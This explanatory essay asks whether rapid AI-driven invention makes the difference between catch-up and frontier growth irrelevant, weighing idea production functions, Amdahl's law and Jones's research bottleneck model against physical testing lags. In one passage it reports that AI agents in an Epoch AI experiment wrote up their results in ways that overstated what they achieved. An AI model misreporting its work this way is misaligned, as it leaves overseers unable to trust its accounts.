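# Does fast invention by AI make the difference between catch-up and frontier growth irrelevant?

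## What are catch-up growth and frontier growth, and why does the difference matter for AI?

Economists distinguish catch-up growth from frontier growth. Catch-up growth comes from adopting designs and methods that already work elsewhere, as when a country builds the kinds of steel mills, power stations and car plants that richer countries have run for years. Frontier growth occurs in an economy that already uses the best methods known, so firms must invent something new to raise productivity further. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, treats the country or countries with the highest levels of technology and income per person as the frontier and, as is usual, uses the United States to represent it.

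Catch-up growth can be much faster than frontier growth. China's GDP grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018, largely by catching up. US GDP per person has grown at about 2 percent a year since 1870, and it did not speed up in those decades. The comparison is rough because the Chinese figure is for total output and the American one is per person, but China's population grew by only about 1 percent a year over the period, which explains little of the gap. Over 39 years, an economy grows about 34-fold at 9.5 percent a year and slightly more than doubles at 2 percent.

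Copying is faster because a working design already exists, earlier users have learned how it fails and what to do about it, and a newcomer can hire the existing suppliers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, cites Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production of the Model 3 in eight months. Tesla had been making that car in California since 2017.

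But catch-up is not automatic. Any number of people can use an idea at once, but the machines that embody it belong to someone and cost money. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) gives the example of Mali, whose income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Mali fell further behind even though British designs were available to copy throughout that period.

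Economies at the frontier have nobody to copy. Davidson attributes their steady 2 percent growth to a rising number of researchers, which offset the increasing amount of research needed for each further improvement.

### The industrial explosion

The distinction has become important in arguments about AI because some researchers expect an industrial explosion, a sharp acceleration of physical output once machines can do the work of building more machines. Today, a country that doubled its factories in a year would lack the workers to staff the new ones, so extra machinery soon stops paying for itself. They argue that if AI systems could run factories and control robots, industry could manufacture its own workforce and use most of its output to expand capacity further. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy using existing American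 production methods could double its output roughly every year.

Doubling time is how long output, or the stock of machines, takes to double. For a yearly growth rate *g* it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), which gives about 35 years at 2 percent and one year at 100 percent. So Binder is describing growth about ten times faster than China's, with no richer economy to learn from.

### How the dispute runs

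People who take this prospect seriously often point to past surges in growth as a guide. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 written debate with Clancy, Besiroglu cited the double-digit growth of China, South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore as a reason not to dismiss very fast growth in advance. Davidson similarly argues that large economies have already grown by about 10 percent a year, and that the 30 percent he calls explosive is only three times that. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman cited manufacturers such as Tesla, which have grown by 30 or even 50 percent a year, and American mobilization in the Second World War. According to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, US gross national product rose by 52 percent between 1939 and 1944, and industrial output tripled.

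| Annual growth | Doubling time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | US GDP per person, long-run average |
| 9.5% | 7.6 years | Chinese GDP, 1979–2018 |
| about 25% | about 3 years | US industrial output, 1939–1944 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Davidson's threshold for explosive growth |
| 100% | 1 year | Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy |

Denain and Rivière used surges of this kind to forecast robot production. They compared how fast production grew before and after a sudden jump in demand. For example, output of American fighter planes went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, and Western output of artillery shells, which had been flat, grew 1.7-fold a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. From the closest cases, they inferred that a demand shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2, and they applied that range to robots. They say they cannot tell whether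 these cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic. They considered only kinds of robot that factories already make, so their forecast includes no time for inventing a new one.

A critic can answer that the surges relied on existing designs. Davidson concedes this about the 10 percent figure, and reports the usual objection that even China, which could adopt all of the West's advanced technology, never sustained more than about 10 percent growth, so 30 percent at the frontier seems out of the question. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* likewise calls such a rate unprecedented even for countries in rapid catch-up. This criticism applies better to East Asia than to wartime America, where some of the weapons were new.

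Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, raised a related worry that the fast-growing companies hire people trained elsewhere and buy from existing suppliers, while a whole economy cannot draw on outside resources. Shulman replied that Tesla became a large share of world demand for its type of battery, so new factories had to be built to supply it. That is a fair answer about physical capacity, but it doesn't address the critic's point about designs.

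There are two replies to the critic. The first, from Binder, is that AI-run industry could grow by copying too. Its managers would not need a richer country to learn from, because they could build the same robot plant, solar factory and smelter over and over. Binder argues that economists link frontier growth to new ideas only because they assume workers can't be manufactured, and that without this assumption, growth can come from repetition.

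The other reply is that AI would invent so quickly that the difference between copying and inventing would stop mattering. Shulman expects the effective number of scientists and engineers to grow from millions to billions or trillions. Besiroglu imagines a thousand times more thought going into research, and argues that researchers could then run many experiments at once, design each one better, and replace some of them with simulation. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell says much of this thinking rests on the standard model, in which technology advances slowly only because so few people do research. He thinks the debate has relied too heavily on that one model.

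Clancy doubted the reply because researchers have to test their ideas as well as think of them, and tests involve waiting for diseases to progress or for rockets to launch and explode. Whether fast invention makes the difference between catch-up and frontier growth irrelevant therefore depends on the steps between having an idea and producing it in quantity.

### From idea to mass production

A new industrial design usually passes through five stages: design, prototype, test, qualification and scale-up. One example is a new reducer, the compact gearbox between a robot's motor and joint that trades speed for turning force. At the design stage, engineers choose the shape of the teeth, the steel and the lubricant, and calculate how the parts will behave. This work is mostly thought and computation, and AI helps most directly here.

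Next the engineers build a prototype, a first physical version, to find problems they missed in their calculations. Somebody has to obtain the steel, cut the gears to within micrometers and assemble them. The engineers then test the gearbox by running it under load until it wears or breaks. After a failure they go back to the design, and they may repeat these steps many times for a difficult product.

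Qualification is the testing and approval that show a material, part or process is fit for a stated use. A gearbox maker has to show that gearboxes from the production line, not just a single unit, will keep working throughout their design life, the period for which a part should work safely. A gearbox in a warehouse robot may need fairly little qualification, while one in an aircraft may need a great deal.

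The last stage is scale-up. Denain and Rivière point out that constructing the building is the smaller part of the work, since the firm must also install and qualify precision equipment, develop the production process and train people to run it. They estimate that the whole stage takes six to nine months for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months.

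The invention lag is the time from a proposed design to its first use in production at scale, so it covers all five stages. A country that is catching up skips most of this lag because others have already done the designing, the prototypes and much of the testing. It mainly has to scale up production, perhaps with some local approval. The critic's point, in concrete terms, is that the record of fast industrial growth largely shows how quickly people can do scale-up, the last stage.

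Adding researchers shortens only some parts of the lag. It does not shorten a sequence of serial steps, in which each step cannot start until an earlier one has finished. Engineers can test a hundred gearboxes at once, but they cannot test a gearbox before they have built it, or fix a fault before they have found it in a test. A step becomes a bottleneck when it limits the whole process because other steps cannot substitute for it.

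AI systems can produce many inventions even if each one takes a long time. If they start a thousand projects every day and each takes five years, then after the first five years they will finish a thousand designs every day. The lag slows progress more when each invention builds on the last, because each project cannot begin until the previous one is finished. Five such projects in a row would take 25 years, however many researchers were available.

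A lag also matters more when the rest of the economy is growing faster. During a five-year lag, output rises by about a tenth in an economy growing at 2 percent a year, and 32-fold in one that doubles every year. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that, similarly, the time needed to raise a child was no constraint when technology took a thousand years to double output, but became one when the doubling time fell to about twenty years. Shulman accepted that an industrial process could impose a similar constraint, such as a crystal that needs a fixed number of days to grow, but had not found a convincing example that would stop fast growth.

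### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

People who call the distinction irrelevant can mean three different things, and a simple model helps to separate them. In a version that Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, set out, machines alone build machines, and the stock of them grows each year at the rate

*sA* − *d*

where *A* is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year, *s* is the share of output that goes back into building machines, and *d* is the share of machines that wear out. Suppose that each machine can build one more in a year, that half of output goes back into machines, and that a tenth of them wear out. The stock then grows by 40 percent a year. Better technology means a higher *A*.

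One meaning is that invention is not needed. The stock of machines grows by 40 percent a year with technology (*A*) fixed. This holds only if machines can replace workers throughout production. As long as they cannot, labor remains the scarce input, and Trammell and Korinek find that sustained growth then requires technology that makes workers more productive, which is the slow frontier growth of the past century. Binder's copying argument also describes growth without invention, although Binder adds that assuming fixed technology would become unrealistic within a few doublings.

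A bolder meaning is that invention is too fast to delay growth. Growth may still depend on a rising *A*, but new designs reach the factory so quickly that nobody has to wait for them. Besiroglu and Shulman come closest to this view. It requires a short invention lag, which a large supply of ideas does not guarantee. According to Trammell and Korinek's review of the models, automating research alone may speed up growth if researchers can do most of the work in parallel, but growth may stay bounded if basic constraints on the research process persist.

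The remaining possibility is that invention speeds up growth, but growth doesn't have to wait for it. Industry expands with the designs it already has, and each new design speeds up growth when it arrives. In the example above, an invention that raised *A* from 1 to 1.5 would raise growth from 40 to 65 percent a year. If the same invention came five years late, the stock of machines would still grow by 40 percent a year until then.

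Evidence that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others. Suppose every new alloy needed five years of testing before anyone could build with it. Where growth depended on new alloys, it would be false that invention is too fast to delay growth. But a factory that can copy itself using the old alloy would keep doing so, and the new alloy would still be worth having when it came.

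## What is the case that AI would make invention fast?

The frontier grows slowly because each improvement takes more research than the last and the supply of researchers grows slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at roughly the same pace throughout.

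The second premise is that AI would end the shortage. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a scientist, but once a company has one AI system that can do research, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. At the same pace, it would grow a hundredfold in five and a half years.

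AI companies already use a lot of this labor. OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This figure measures hours worked and is only weak evidence of how much the agents discover.

The last premise is that more research brings faster progress, which Davidson supports with evidence from history. For most of the past 10,000 years, better technology raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. In the late 19th century, birth rates fell in the richer countries, and extra output stopped producing extra people. AI could restore this feedback loop, because an economy can spend its extra output on more AI researchers.

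How much faster progress would become depends on how much each extra researcher adds.

### The idea production function

Economists describe the link between research and progress with an idea production function:

*g* = *c* × *A*^(−β) × *R*^λ

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of technology and *A* is its current level. *R* is research input, the number of researchers or the equivalent in AI. The constant *c* scales the equation to fit the data. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the rate less than doubles because researchers duplicate some of each other's work or have to wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

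A hundredfold increase in research input speeds up progress 100 times if λ is 1, but only 10 times if λ is 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse follow Bloom and colleagues in using 0.75, which gives a speed-up of about 32 times. They set β to 2.4. With these values, technology improves by 1.25 percent a year if the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, as it has for about a century.

The effect of a single jump in research input soon fades. Suppose research input rises a hundredfold overnight and stays there. With the same values, technology at first improves by about 40 percent a year and doubles in about four and a half years, instead of the usual 56. But by then ideas are about five times harder to find, so the next doubling takes 24 years. For invention to stay fast, the number of AI researchers has to keep growing.

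### Automating research, production or both

Trammell and Korinek use this function to consider the case where machines do the research while people still do most of the producing. If technology doubles, output also doubles and pays for twice as many research machines. With λ at 0.75, the extra machines speed up research by a factor of 1.7, but with β at 2.4, ideas have become 5.3 times harder to find, so progress slows. Progress can keep its pace only if λ is at least as large as β, and Bloom and colleagues put λ at about a third of β.

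On that estimate, automating research alone would not sustain even ordinary exponential growth if the population stayed constant. With a growing population, it would raise the long-run growth rate by half. But Trammell and Korinek expect a burst of rapid progress first, as research spending rises sharply, and note that it could lead to earlier development of the machines that automate everything else.

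They also give several reasons why AI research might do better than the historical figure. The average ability of researchers may have fallen as research has employed a larger share of the population, whereas a company can copy its best AI system as often as it likes. Correcting for this raises the ratio of λ to β from about 1/3 to about 3/5. AI systems can grow larger as well as more numerous, and a larger system may be able to combine more ideas at once than a human brain can.

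The ratio also varies a lot between fields. For semiconductors it is about 5, if the industry depends little on discoveries made elsewhere. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates for AI itself of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of research. They calculate that, at those values, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation if nothing else slowed it down.

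| Field of research | Ratio of λ to β |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 |
| Whole economy, corrected for researchers' ability | about 3/5 |
| AI, three areas | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Semiconductors | about 5 |

These figures support the second premise better than the third. They suggest that AI could multiply the supply of AI researchers very quickly, because returns are highest in the fields that make AI cheaper and better, but not that each researcher would find a gearbox or an alloy as easy to improve as AI. The best available guide for such products is the much lower figure for the whole economy, although it averages over industries that differ widely.

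The outlook changes if machines also take over production, because some of the growing output can then go into research, which raises output again. The strength of this loop depends on how much output rises when the stock of machines grows. According to Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, growth keeps accelerating if two numbers add up to more than 1. The first is the ratio of λ to β, which they put at 0.32. The second is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines grows by one percent. Today the second number is about a third, so the sum is about 0.65. If machines could do all the work, the second number would be about 1, and the sum would be about 1.3.

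On the economy-wide estimate, lasting acceleration depends on factories that can build more factories and computers, so the argument from fast invention partly relies on the argument from copying. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production would raise growth dramatically in almost any standard model, but are less sure that automating research alone would.

One of their doubts is whether private companies would keep paying for research if inventions arrived ever faster. A company profits from a better process only until someone invents an even better one, and as that period shrank towards zero, companies would stop paying. This limit is weaker than it first appears, because a government could pay instead or a company could invent for its own use. But it shows that having plenty of researchers would not guarantee a matching number of inventions.

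### Feedback between industries

The calculations so far treat technology as a single quantity. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) instead model several research sectors that help one another. For example, better chips make software research more productive, and better software helps with chip design. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

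In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and within six years the economy reaches a singularity, the date at which output in the equations becomes infinite. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the best reading of the result is that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

The four researchers explain their assumptions in the column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 percent would be enough for explosive growth, and 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research counts for about ten times as much as automating one in final goods production. They warn that an economy just past the threshold might still take many decades to reach the singularity.

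The low thresholds come partly from the formula they use to combine tasks, Cobb–Douglas, in which more of one task can always make up for less of another. For the gearbox, this means enough extra calculation could make up for any shortage of test rigs, which a critic of fast invention would deny. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important in the economics of AI, but reply that growth could still become explosive if AI took over new tasks fast enough to offset the bottlenecks.

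This reply works best for tasks that are slow because people do them. If engineers don't have time to read test results, AI can read them instead. It works less well for tasks that are slow no matter who does them. A robot can run an endurance test on a gearbox, but the gears will still take just as long to wear.

### The technology explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the argument to technology as a whole. They expect a technology explosion, meaning a large and lasting increase in the rate of technological progress. They think it more likely than not that AI would produce a century's worth of progress within a decade. They define a century's worth of progress as what the world would achieve in a hundred years if the number of researchers kept growing by 4 percent a year.

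They calculate that with λ at 0.75, making progress ten times faster would require about 21.5 times as much research, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is 10. Ideas would also get harder to find ten times as quickly, so research input would have to grow by 40 percent a year rather than 4 percent to sustain that pace. Over ten years, that is a further 29-fold increase. Multiplying the two increases gives roughly 600-fold, or about one doubling a year for a decade.

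They expect AI to provide far more than that. On the trends they describe, the computing power needed to run a model of given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these multiply AI research labor by 25 each year. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, research effort grows fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers. Over a decade, that is a ten-million-fold increase, which in their equation gives more than 300 years of progress.

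The margin is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were off by a lot. MacAskill and Moorhouse try two corrections. First, they suppose that thinking makes up 70 percent of research, and physical labor and equipment the rest. If the physical part did not grow at all, the initial jump in thinking would have to be nearly four times larger. To be safe, they allow for a factor of ten, which is still tiny next to a factor of ten million. But they combine the two parts with the same Cobb–Douglas formula, so this correction also assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments.

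Their second correction lowers the estimate further. It assumes that AI researchers do the work that is easy to divide up first, and then spend more and more of their time waiting for experiments that have to happen in order. Multiplying research by ten million then raises technology growth only from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent. That is still a 13-fold speed-up, but the calculation ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case is no longer clear once this is included. So most of the apparent safety margin depends on the form of the equation, which nobody has been able to test with anything like ten million times as many researchers.

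They also point out that the overall rate of progress is an average, so the slowest fields need not hold it back. Even with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics, they argue, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could add up to a century of progress in a decade. That may well be true of technology in general, but advances in mathematics can't substitute for better parts in a factory. A critic who says that industrial growth needs new machines and materials is talking about some of the fields that could lag even while the average rises quickly.

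They also allow for fixed lags of a few years before extra research affects technology. They think such lags would delay the decade in which a century's worth of progress happens, but not prevent it. This reasoning holds for independent projects, but less well for inventions that build on one another.

### Learning more from each experiment

Multiplying researchers is only one way AI might speed up invention. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to treating research input as a head count, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper therefore distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power. A fairly small number of exceptional AI researchers might make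 discoveries that are beyond any number of mediocre ones, even a billion of whom might achieve little.

The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes up the second possibility and argues that better minds need fewer experiments. It first concedes that researchers who think a thousand times faster would not necessarily invent things a thousand times faster. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes because the hour in the shop remains.

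Thinking can also reduce the time in the shop, according to this argument. Sometimes old data already contain the answer. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit years before the famous test during the 1919 eclipse, so a careful physicist had good reason to believe it without waiting. In other cases researchers can replace one slow test with many quick, less reliable ones, or run several tests at once and separate the results afterwards. They might also build a device that works whichever of their ten best guesses is right.

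Engineers already do some of this when tests are expensive. Programmers often release software that does not quite work and fix it later, because changes are easy to make. Teams that build space probes cannot do that, so they spend far longer getting the design right and pack as many instruments as they can into each launch. The site also cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and mapped most of the genome in its last two years, using improved methods and equipment.

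These are good reasons to expect fewer and better experiments, but they don't show how large the gain would be. The genome project still took 13 years, and it sped up late partly because of new machines that somebody first had to build. Relativity is also a favorable example, because a few simple laws govern Mercury's orbit and astronomers had measured it for decades. An engineer who wants to know how a new lubricant behaves after three years in a hot gearbox may find no existing data to reinterpret. A better mind could learn a lot from the failures of similar earlier products, but those failures become less informative the further a new design departs from them.

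### AI's record as an inventor

AI has advanced quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does in general. Neither field needs a laboratory to test ideas.

AI can also replace some laboratory work with calculation. Researchers have used AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, to predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AlphaFold did in one year what would have taken experimental methods 80 years at their current pace. They add that AlphaFold does not fully predict how a protein behaves, and that experiments still reveal finer details that matter for drugs.

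In AI research, which is mostly digital, the record is mixed. Companies report rapid gains. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that AI models are quickly improving at the skills needed for AI research and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Their organization, the evaluation group METR (2026), warns that reports of AI's contributions to research include successes more often than failures, and so are hard to generalize from.

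*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tried to avoid that problem by setting a test with a known answer. AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the agents had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best result gave 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and their write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

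The test covered a single technique, and AI changes within months. But it involved no laboratory, materials or waiting for parts, so physical steps cannot explain the shortfall. The models had plenty of chances to experiment and did not find the idea.

Other work suggests that AI has been better at refining known ideas than at finding new ones. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models do AI research on their own without internet access, and none came up with a fundamentally new method. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI-written program for one of the calculations in AlphaFold. The program ran over 15 percent faster than the best human version, but the experts who had set the task called its approach "similar to the current best humans, but executed better." The article contrasts this with Muon, a training method that people invented in 2024, which cut the time needed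 to train a small language model by 21 percent.

Refinement may be very valuable to industry. A better tooth profile for a gear, or a cheaper way to cut one, can raise output without any new principle. It is less clear that refinement alone could produce the centuries of progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

AI's success in mathematics doesn't show that it will do as well in engineering, for two reasons. The first is the kind of feedback available for training. Chan and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to fast feedback that a computer can verify. A model attempts a problem, a computer checks the result, and the model learns from it. A developer can repeat this millions of times. In fields such as biology, Chan and colleagues expect models to depend more on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier or more expensive. Much of engineering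 also depends on such feedback, so AI may improve at it more slowly than at mathematics, even with the same computing power.

The second reason is that reasoning alone can't show that an invention works. A proof is complete once every step follows from the axioms, and a computer can check the steps. Engineers have no complete set of axioms for a gearbox. They can calculate the load on each tooth, but the result depends on measured properties of the steel, small errors in cutting and how the lubricant ages. If any of those figures is wrong, the gearbox can fail even if the calculation contains no mistakes. An AI system could therefore propose a thousand good designs in an afternoon without establishing which of them will last.

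## How much can intelligence speed up research when some steps are physical?

Suppose a company needs ten years to develop a new gearbox, four years of thinking and six of physical work, and each step has to wait for the one before. If AI does the thinking a thousand times faster, the four years shrink to a day and a half, but the physical work still takes six years. Thinking a million times faster would save only about another day and a half.

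This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, which engineers use to work out how much one faster component speeds up a whole computer. If a fraction *f* of the total time goes *S* times faster and nothing else changes, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

In the gearbox example, AI does a share *f* = 0.4 of the work *S* = 1,000 times faster, so the whole job goes 1.67 times faster. However large *S* becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to computer hardware. If writing a design takes a fifth of the time and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster. An infinitely fast AI would raise that to 1.25.

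The answer depends heavily on *f*, and the published values are mostly guesses. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the turbulence researcher Duraisamy suggests that AI could speed up perhaps 90 percent of the work in pure mathematics but only 30 percent in commercial aviation, where companies still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of tests and set up production lines. Those shares limit the overall speedup to 10 times in mathematics and about 1.4 times in aviation.

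*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also uses a figure of 90 percent, to explain a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. In this paper, the 90 percent is routine work, including experiments, and AI can't compress the chain of new insights. Duraisamy, by contrast, expects AI to help most with insight and least with physical work. Amdahl's law can't be used to decide which view is right, because the value of *f* is an input to it.

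The shares can also change as AI improves. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A ceiling of ten for mathematics now looks too low, because computers can both find and check many of the proofs. Aviation's ceiling would rise in the same way only if AI also sped up the tests and the production lines.

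Real projects are also less orderly than the formula assumes. Engineers can test one part while designing the next, so a project may finish sooner even if the total work stays the same. But if finished designs are already waiting for a free test rig, designing faster saves no time. The length of a project depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another.

### Jones's model of research

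Amdahl's law also leaves out money. A company that saves on thinking can spend more on tests, and a model by the Northwestern University economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for this. The model divides research into many tasks. People do some of them, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, do the rest. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it does, how well it does them, and a number θ (theta) that measures how much weak tasks hold back strong ones.

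θ determines what kind of average turns the output of the separate tasks into overall progress. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so doing more of one task fully makes up for doing less of another. At θ = 0 it is the geometric mean, which is the Cobb–Douglas formula that Davidson and MacAskill use. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which low values count for much more. Take two equally important tasks that each start with an output of 1. If the output of one task rises without limit, the geometric mean also rises without limit, but the harmonic mean only goes from 1 to 2. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the weakest task alone comes to set the pace.

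Jones then asks how fast a laboratory with a fixed budget can progress if it divides its money among the tasks as well as possible. Let *k* be the cost of one unit of output on a given task. The best plan is to spend on each task in proportion to *k*^*b*, where *b* = θ/(θ − 1). Progress per dollar is then proportional to

(sum of *k*^*b* over all tasks)^(−1/*b*)

Suppose machine tasks take a share *s* of the spending. Because spending is proportional to *k*^*b*, they also make up a share *s* of the sum. Now let the machines become so good that their tasks cost nothing. If θ is negative, *b* is positive, so the machines' part of the sum falls to zero and a fraction 1 − *s* of the sum remains. Progress per dollar rises by a factor of

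(1 − *s*)^(−1/*b*)

This is the ceiling, however intelligent the machines become, as long as people keep the tasks they do now.

Pay makes up about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so Jones sets *s* at one-third. At θ = −1, *b* is one-half and the ceiling is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. Even that is too high, because the other third also covers buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, a sixth of the original costs disappears instead of a third, and the ceiling falls to (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

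AI can achieve much more by taking over tasks that people do. If people keep a fraction ρ (rho) of their current tasks, the ceiling becomes (ρ(1 − *s*))^(−1/*b*). The ceiling is 4 if AI does 25 percent of human research tasks, and 225 if it does 90 percent.

But the figure of 225 holds only if every machine in the laboratory, including the test rigs, becomes infinitely productive. Jones warns that such gains are harder to reach if AI does only some of the machine tasks. By his formula, if half of the machine spending goes on equipment that doesn't improve, the ceiling falls from 225 to about 18. Even if AI took over every human task, that equipment would still limit the gain to 36.

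| What AI does perfectly | Share of original costs left | Ceiling at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of present machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All present machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |
| Half of machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | about 18 |
| Half of machine tasks and all human tasks | 1/6 | 36 |

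Jones concludes that the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. At θ = −1, AI would have to take over about half of human research tasks to make progress ten times faster, and with only half it would have to be almost infinitely productive at them. If it took over 80 percent, machines about ten times as productive as today's would be enough.

China grew nearly five times as fast as the United States has in the long run, so as a rough estimate, invention would have to speed up by that much for frontier growth to match China's catch-up growth. By Jones's formula, AI could achieve that by perfecting all machine tasks and just under a third of human ones. If half of the machine spending went on equipment that stayed the same, AI would need to take over more than half of the human tasks.

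That comparison assumes that growth rises in step with research, which Jones doubts. He describes a double bottleneck in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. He also calculates only the initial speed-up, which fades if ideas become harder to find.

### Money and calendar time

Jones measures progress per dollar, not per year. The ceiling of 2.25 is the product of two gains of 1.5. The first comes from finishing the machine tasks instantly. Amdahl's law gives the same 1.5 when a third of the time disappears, and Jones points out that it also combines speeds by a harmonic mean. The second gain comes from moving the money saved on machine tasks to the human tasks, which then have 50% more money.

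That second gain would raise progress per dollar, but it may not bring the first usable result any sooner. A company with more money for tests can buy more rigs and learn about more gearboxes, but if a gearbox has to run for 16 months before it shows wear, extra rigs won't shorten that time.

In another respect, Jones's ceilings are too low for a fast-growing economy, because he holds the research budget fixed. In his model, a laboratory with twice the budget progresses twice as fast. An industrial explosion would multiply research budgets, and robots could build more test rigs. The shortage of equipment might then end quite quickly, but steps that must be done in order would still cause delays.

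### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The ceilings depend heavily on θ. If AI perfects every task machines now do and *s* is one-third, the ceiling is 1.5 when the weakest task alone sets the pace, 2.25 at θ = −1, 3.4 at θ = −0.5 and 86 at θ = −0.1. There is no ceiling when θ is zero or above.

Jones's main evidence for a θ near −1 comes from research teams. Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019) compared the impact of papers and patents with the individual citation records of the people who wrote them. A team's impact was typically close to the harmonic average of its members' records, so the weaker members counted for more than the stronger ones. Jones reports that θ was negative in all of the hundreds of fields studied. But the study measured how people combine with other people, and Jones acknowledges that it didn't vary the machines, so it could be quite wrong as a guide to how far better thinking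 can replace a test rig.

He also notes that a computer takes about a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly that much. Telescopes and microscopes similarly outperform the human eye by enormous factors. These examples are good evidence against values of θ near 1, but weaker evidence about advanced AI, which would improve most thinking tasks at once rather than just one. No one knows how slowly economics would have advanced without computers, either.

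Measurements from AI research itself are mixed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing power as the prices of the two changed between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input replaces another. A σ of 0.5 corresponds to θ = −1, and a σ above 1 means there is no ceiling.

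Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which would mean that clever researchers can easily make up for a lack of computing power. They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power, reasoning that a useful experiment needs more computing power as models get bigger. The same data then gave a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't make up for missing experiments at all. Both estimates use only 27 observations and a guess that every company spent a third as much computing power on research as on training. The difference between them still matters for industry, where it is just as unclear what counts as an experiment. Extra thinking might easily replace some hours on a small test rig but not a trial of the full-sized machine.

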